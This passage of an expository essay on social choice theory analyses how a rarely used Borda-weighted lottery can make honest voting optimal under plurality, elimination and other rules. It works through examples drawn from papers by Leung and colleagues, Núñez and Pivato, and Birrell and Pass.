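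The same three candidates ran again that November, with a fourth who got less than 2 per cent. The August result was the best poll Palin's supporters could have had, but she still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich, and Graham-Squire and McCune see little sign that many voters reacted strategically. An exponentially small gain from voting strategically can explain their behaviour without any margin. A Palin supporter who took the August shares as the probabilities for an electorate of the same size would put the chance of a Palin–Begich tie below 10⁻⁵¹.

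If voters were honest whenever lying gained them little, though, plurality voters should also be honest in lopsided races, and many in Britain seem not to have been. Eggers and Vivyan describe strategic voting as fundamental to understanding how electoral systems shape results. These voters may again differ from Palin's supporters because working out how to lie takes more effort under instant runoff.

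## A small lottery that rewards honest ballots

Under repeated plurality elimination, a voter with a coarse belief may still gain from lying, though the expected gain is exponentially small. Leung and colleagues therefore have a lottery very rarely replace their rule, and any false ballot in that lottery lowers the voter's expected utility. If the expected loss from the lottery outweighs the expected gain under the main rule, honest voting is exactly optimal.

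### What a lie costs in the lottery

The lottery draws one of the n voters at random and elects her j-th choice with probability proportional to m − j. With three candidates, her first choice wins with probability 2/3, her second with 1/3 and her last with 0.

Random dictatorship would not do here. It uses only first places, so a voter loses nothing by lying about the order of the others.

Núñez and Pivato (2019), in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, describe the same lottery as drawing a voter and a pair of candidates at random, then electing whichever of the two she ranks higher. Her j-th choice wins m − j of the m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the two descriptions give the same probabilities. Honesty is optimal because an honest ballot elects the candidate she prefers from any pair, while a false ballot would elect the other for some pairs.

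A lie therefore costs her the difference in utility for each pair that she puts in the wrong order, multiplied by the chance that the lottery draws her and that pair:

cost = 2/(m(m − 1)n) · Σ |u(x) − u(y)|,

where the sum runs over the reversed pairs. Every false ballot reverses at least one pair. If any two of her utilities are at least α apart, the cost is at least 2α/(m(m − 1)n), which is α/(3n) with three candidates.

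Suppose the supporter of C has utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 for C, B and A, in an electorate of about 10,000. If the lottery draws her, her expected utility is 0.967 with an honest ballot and 0.933 with a ballot that puts B first. The chance that it draws her is about 1 in 10,000, so the lottery lowers her expected utility from lying by about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶.

A voter who likes B almost as much as C loses almost nothing in the lottery by putting B first, and she also has the most to gain from that lie under plurality. Leung and colleagues therefore assume coarse utilities as well as coarse beliefs at this step.

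### How often the lottery has to run

Suppose the lottery runs with probability q and the main rule with probability 1 − q, whatever the ballots are. If a lie gains at most ε under the main rule, its overall effect on the voter is at most

(1 − q)ε − q · 2α/(m(m − 1)n).

This is zero or less, and honesty is optimal, if

q/(1 − q) ≥ m(m − 1)nε/(2α).

When the right-hand side is small, q has to be about that large, which is of order εn/α. With three candidates it is 3εn/α.

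The table applies the condition to the supporter of C when the main rule is plurality.

| Expected shares of A, B and C | Other voters | Gain from the lie under plurality | Cost of the lie in the lottery | Smallest q that keeps her honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 40, 15 | 10,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05% |
| 43.5, 41.5, 15 | 10,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.1% |
| 43.5, 41.5, 15 | 1,000,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁹⁸ |
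| 50, 50, 0 | 10,000 | 0.0072 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.95% |
| 50, 50, 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.00072 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.995% |
| A anywhere from 49 to 53, B the rest | 1,000,000 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.85% |

A voter's expected loss from lying falls like 1/n, because the lottery is less likely to draw any particular voter in a larger electorate. A rare lottery can therefore deter lying only if the gain from lying under the main rule falls faster than 1/n. In a tied plurality race the gain falls like 1/√n, so the lottery would have to replace the main rule almost all the time, and more often with a million voters than with 10,000. In the last row the voter is unsure of the shares, so her gain and loss shrink at the same rate. The lottery then has to run 99.85 per cent of the time in electorates of either size.

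### Completing the elimination rule

Elimination with a margin easily passes this test. With a million voters, three candidates, a margin of 10,000 votes (δ = 1/6), and beliefs and utilities on a grid of 0.05, the gain from lying is below 10⁻²⁰. A lottery with q = 6 × 10⁻¹³ is enough to offset it.

A designer doesn't know α, so Leung and colleagues use the lower bound 1/n, which holds once the electorate is large enough for their theorem. This makes q of order n²ε, so they require ε to shrink faster than 1/n². In the example, q becomes 3 × 10⁻⁸, or one election in 33 million. The finished rule makes honesty exactly optimal for every coarse i.i.d. belief in a large enough electorate. The theorem that allows only near-copies of random dictatorship doesn't apply here, because it requires honesty under all i.i.d. beliefs.

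Coarse utilities also solve a problem in the last count. If three equally popular candidates survive and alphabetical order breaks ties, a voter who likes two of them almost equally can gain about 0.4/N by lying, which is too much for a rare lottery to offset. But if her utilities are at least 0.05 apart, by lying she also loses at least 0.05 times the amount her vote would add to her favourite's chance of winning. With 10,000 voters this loss is about 0.0004, ten times the gain, so she votes honestly whatever the tie-break.

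### Voters who know every other ballot

Birrell and Pass make no assumption about voters' beliefs. They limit the gain from lying to ε at every profile and ask how closely a randomised rule can then approximate a given deterministic one.

Birrell and Pass base their measure of closeness on the fact that real elections miscount and lose ballots. An outcome is δ-close to the right one if changing at most δ ballots would make the original rule produce it. Procaccia's earlier paper, *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?* (2010), required exact strategy-proofness and measured closeness by the winner's score. Birrell and Pass report that with four candidates, his version of plurality elects someone who has on average two thirds of the true winner's votes. They add that some rules, such as the American electoral college, have no natural score.

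Their construction, in which a candidate's chance of winning falls linearly with the number of ballots that would have to change, always gives an outcome within about m(m + 1)/ε ballots of the right one. With 100 million voters and three candidates this means:

| Largest gain from lying, at any profile | Ballots by which the outcome can be off |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12,000 |
| 0.0001 | 120,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1.2 million |
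| 0.00000012 | 100 million, which is no guarantee at all |

The positive result needs an ε that shrinks more slowly than 1/n, although Leung and colleagues summarise it as holding for ε of order 1/n. The bound also covers groups of colluding voters, but it weakens with the square of the group's size. To keep the combined gain of a group of ten below 0.001, the rule has to tolerate an error of 1.2 million ballots.

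Birrell and Pass consider 12,000 ballots well within the normal error of a national election, but voters might disagree. If A leads B by 12,000 votes, 6,000 ballots would have to change for B to win, and at ε = 0.001 the rule elects B a third of the time. Making the probabilities fall exponentially instead of linearly makes a near-correct result more likely. At the same ε, the chance of an outcome more than 5,000 ballots off is then at most 14 per cent, compared with up to 54 per cent under the linear version.

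Birrell and Pass prove that, without assumptions about voters' beliefs, no approximately strategy-proof rule can elect the original winner with high probability at every profile unless the original rule is a dictatorship. With three candidates, their proof rules out any probability of about two thirds or more. A shorter argument lowers this threshold to about one half. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, some voter can change the original winner from x to y, whom she ranks higher. Suppose her utility is close to 1 for y and everyone above y, and close to 0 for x and everyone below x. If the randomised rule elects the original winner with probability p at both profiles, her expected utility is at most about 1 − p if she votes honestly and at least about p if she lies. She therefore gains at least about 2p − 1 by lying, which exceeds ε when p exceeds (1 + ε)/2.

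The lottery also helps prove Birrell and Pass's theorem about very small gains. If no lie gains more than ε under a rule, with ε below 1/(nm³), the rule can be mixed with the lottery so that honesty becomes optimal at every profile. By Gibbard's theorem on rules that use chance, the mixture consists only of unilateral and duple rules. The original rule is part of the mixture, so it must consist of such rules too.

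As noted earlier, the proof covers only evenly spaced utilities, because a voter who finds two candidates nearly equal loses little in the lottery by ranking them in the wrong order. Requiring all utilities to be at least α apart doesn't repair this, because Gibbard's theorem fails under that restriction. For example, a rule that runs plurality with probability of about α/(3n) and the lottery otherwise is then strategy-proof at every profile, because the expected loss from lying in the lottery outweighs even a full gain of 1 under plurality. With 10,000 voters and α = 0.5, this rule would use plurality about once in 60,000 elections.

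### Any deterministic rule, if near-ties are rare enough

Núñez and Pivato apply the lottery to any deterministic anonymous rule. Voters may hold any beliefs about the other ballots, including that they are correlated, as long as no voter considers a near-tie too likely. Let τ be the highest probability that any voter gives to a profile at which a single ballot could change the winner. They call a set of beliefs regular for a voting rule if N · τ goes to zero as the number of voters N grows.

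Their lottery runs with probability q = √(Nτ), or always if that exceeds 1. With three candidates, a voter who lies gains at most τ under the main rule and loses at least α/(3N) if the lottery runs, so honesty is optimal if α is at least 3Nτ/q, which equals 3√(Nτ). With this choice of q, both the probability of the lottery and the utility gap α needed to guarantee an honest ballot go to zero as Nτ does.

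At every profile, the new rule is guaranteed to elect the original rule's winner with probability at least 1 − q. Also, for any distribution of utilities the designer has in mind, the probability that a given voter finds honesty optimal goes to 1. A few voters with nearly equal utilities may still lie. Núñez and Pivato think these voters are unlikely to change the outcome, which is plausible where the race isn't close.

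Suppose the voters in a three-candidate plurality election all expect some candidate to lead by at least five points, and we use Hoeffding's bound for τ. With 10,000 voters, q is 27 per cent and the guarantee covers nobody, because it requires a utility gap larger than ½. With 20,000 voters, q is 0.07 per cent and a gap of 0.002 is enough. With 50,000, q is about 10⁻¹¹.

Regularity excludes impartial culture and the tied race. This doesn't trouble Núñez and Pivato, who don't find impartial culture remotely plausible as a model of a real society. But regularity also excludes a voter who thinks A's share is between 49 and 53 per cent. For her, N · τ is at least 25 in any large electorate, so the formula sets q to 1 and the lottery replaces the election. This exclusion is more serious because such uncertainty is normal, and the counts of one-vote margins in American elections also fit a rate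 of 1/N.

A draft of the paper offers a second sufficient condition, meant for voters who expect herd behaviour, which requires the spread of the difference between two candidates' totals to grow faster than N. No belief can satisfy this condition, because each voter gives a candidate between 0 and 1 points and the difference therefore always lies between −N and N. Beliefs about herds can still be regular if the voter is sure that the result will be lopsided, whichever candidate the herd favours.

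Núñez and Pivato also prove that honest voting by everyone is an equilibrium in large electorates if beliefs are regular when everyone votes honestly and the same minimum utility gap holds for all voters. They do not show that it is the only equilibrium.

The idea extends to ballots that aren't rankings. Under approval voting, where voters approve as many candidates as they like, the lottery draws a voter and a candidate. It elects that candidate if the voter approved them, and otherwise elects one drawn at random from the whole list. The voter then does best to approve exactly the candidates they prefer to a random draw from the list. Núñez and Pivato credit a similar device to Jean-François Laslier and Jörgen Weibull, who gave each juror a small chance of deciding the outcome alone so that jurors would vote according to their own information.

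### What the lottery does to the result

Núñez and Pivato note that random dictatorship lets one voter impose an outcome that is the worst for everybody else. The lottery has the same flaw, but they answer that it almost never runs. When it does, compromise candidates fare somewhat better than under random dictatorship, because each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to her Borda score. In the earlier example, where half the voters rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, the lottery elects each candidate a third of the time. This gives every voter an expected utility of 0.63, compared with 0.5 under random dictatorship. With q = 3 × 10⁻⁸ and a utility scale worth $10,000, the possibility of the lottery costs each voter at most 0.03 cents.

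People may object to a particular result of the lottery rather than to its expected harm. If it elected someone whom most voters ranked last, there would be strong pressure to hold the election again. The lottery would give voters who foresaw this no reason to vote honestly, so it works only if the authorities can commit to its result.

The lottery also breaks Pareto efficiency. If everybody ranks A, B, C, it still elects B a third of the time. Leung and colleagues reply that they are considering elections with more than 10,000 voters, where the probability of such a failure is on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. That figure depends on how coarse the beliefs are. With 10,000 voters, the bounds for elimination with a margin reach 2⁻¹⁰⁰ only for beliefs that a voter could form by asking at most three people. With a grid of 0.05, reaching 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes roughly 300,000 voters, even with the best margin for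 that grid. Their answer holds for national elections, and a failure probability of one in a billion would also be harmless.

The penalty is probably too small for real voters to notice. With a million voters and q = 3 × 10⁻⁸, the chance that the lottery uses a given voter's ballot is 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If her utilities are 0.05 apart, lying lowers her expected utility by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. That is 50,000 times what she could gain by lying, so a voter who maximized expected utility exactly would vote honestly. But people who would ignore a penalty this small would also ignore a gain of 10⁻²⁰, so for them the elimination rule was good enough without the lottery.

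Núñez and Pivato compare the lottery to random tax audits, which deter evasion although most people never face one. The comparison fits in one respect, since a dishonest voter whose ballot the lottery uses gets a worse expected result than if she had been honest. But a tax authority can raise the fine when audits are rare, whereas a voter can never lose more than the difference in how much she values two candidates.

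Deterrence also depends on how voters judge two small probabilities. The chance that the lottery draws a given voter is exactly 1/n, and the designer can announce q. But the voter has to guess the chance of a near-tie, and people may guess far too high. In the election with 20,000 voters and a five-point lead, the supporter of C has an expected loss of about 10⁻⁹ from the lottery if she puts B first. If she believes that her vote has one chance in 10,000 of deciding between A and B, she expects to gain about 70,000 times that much by lying, so she will vote for B.
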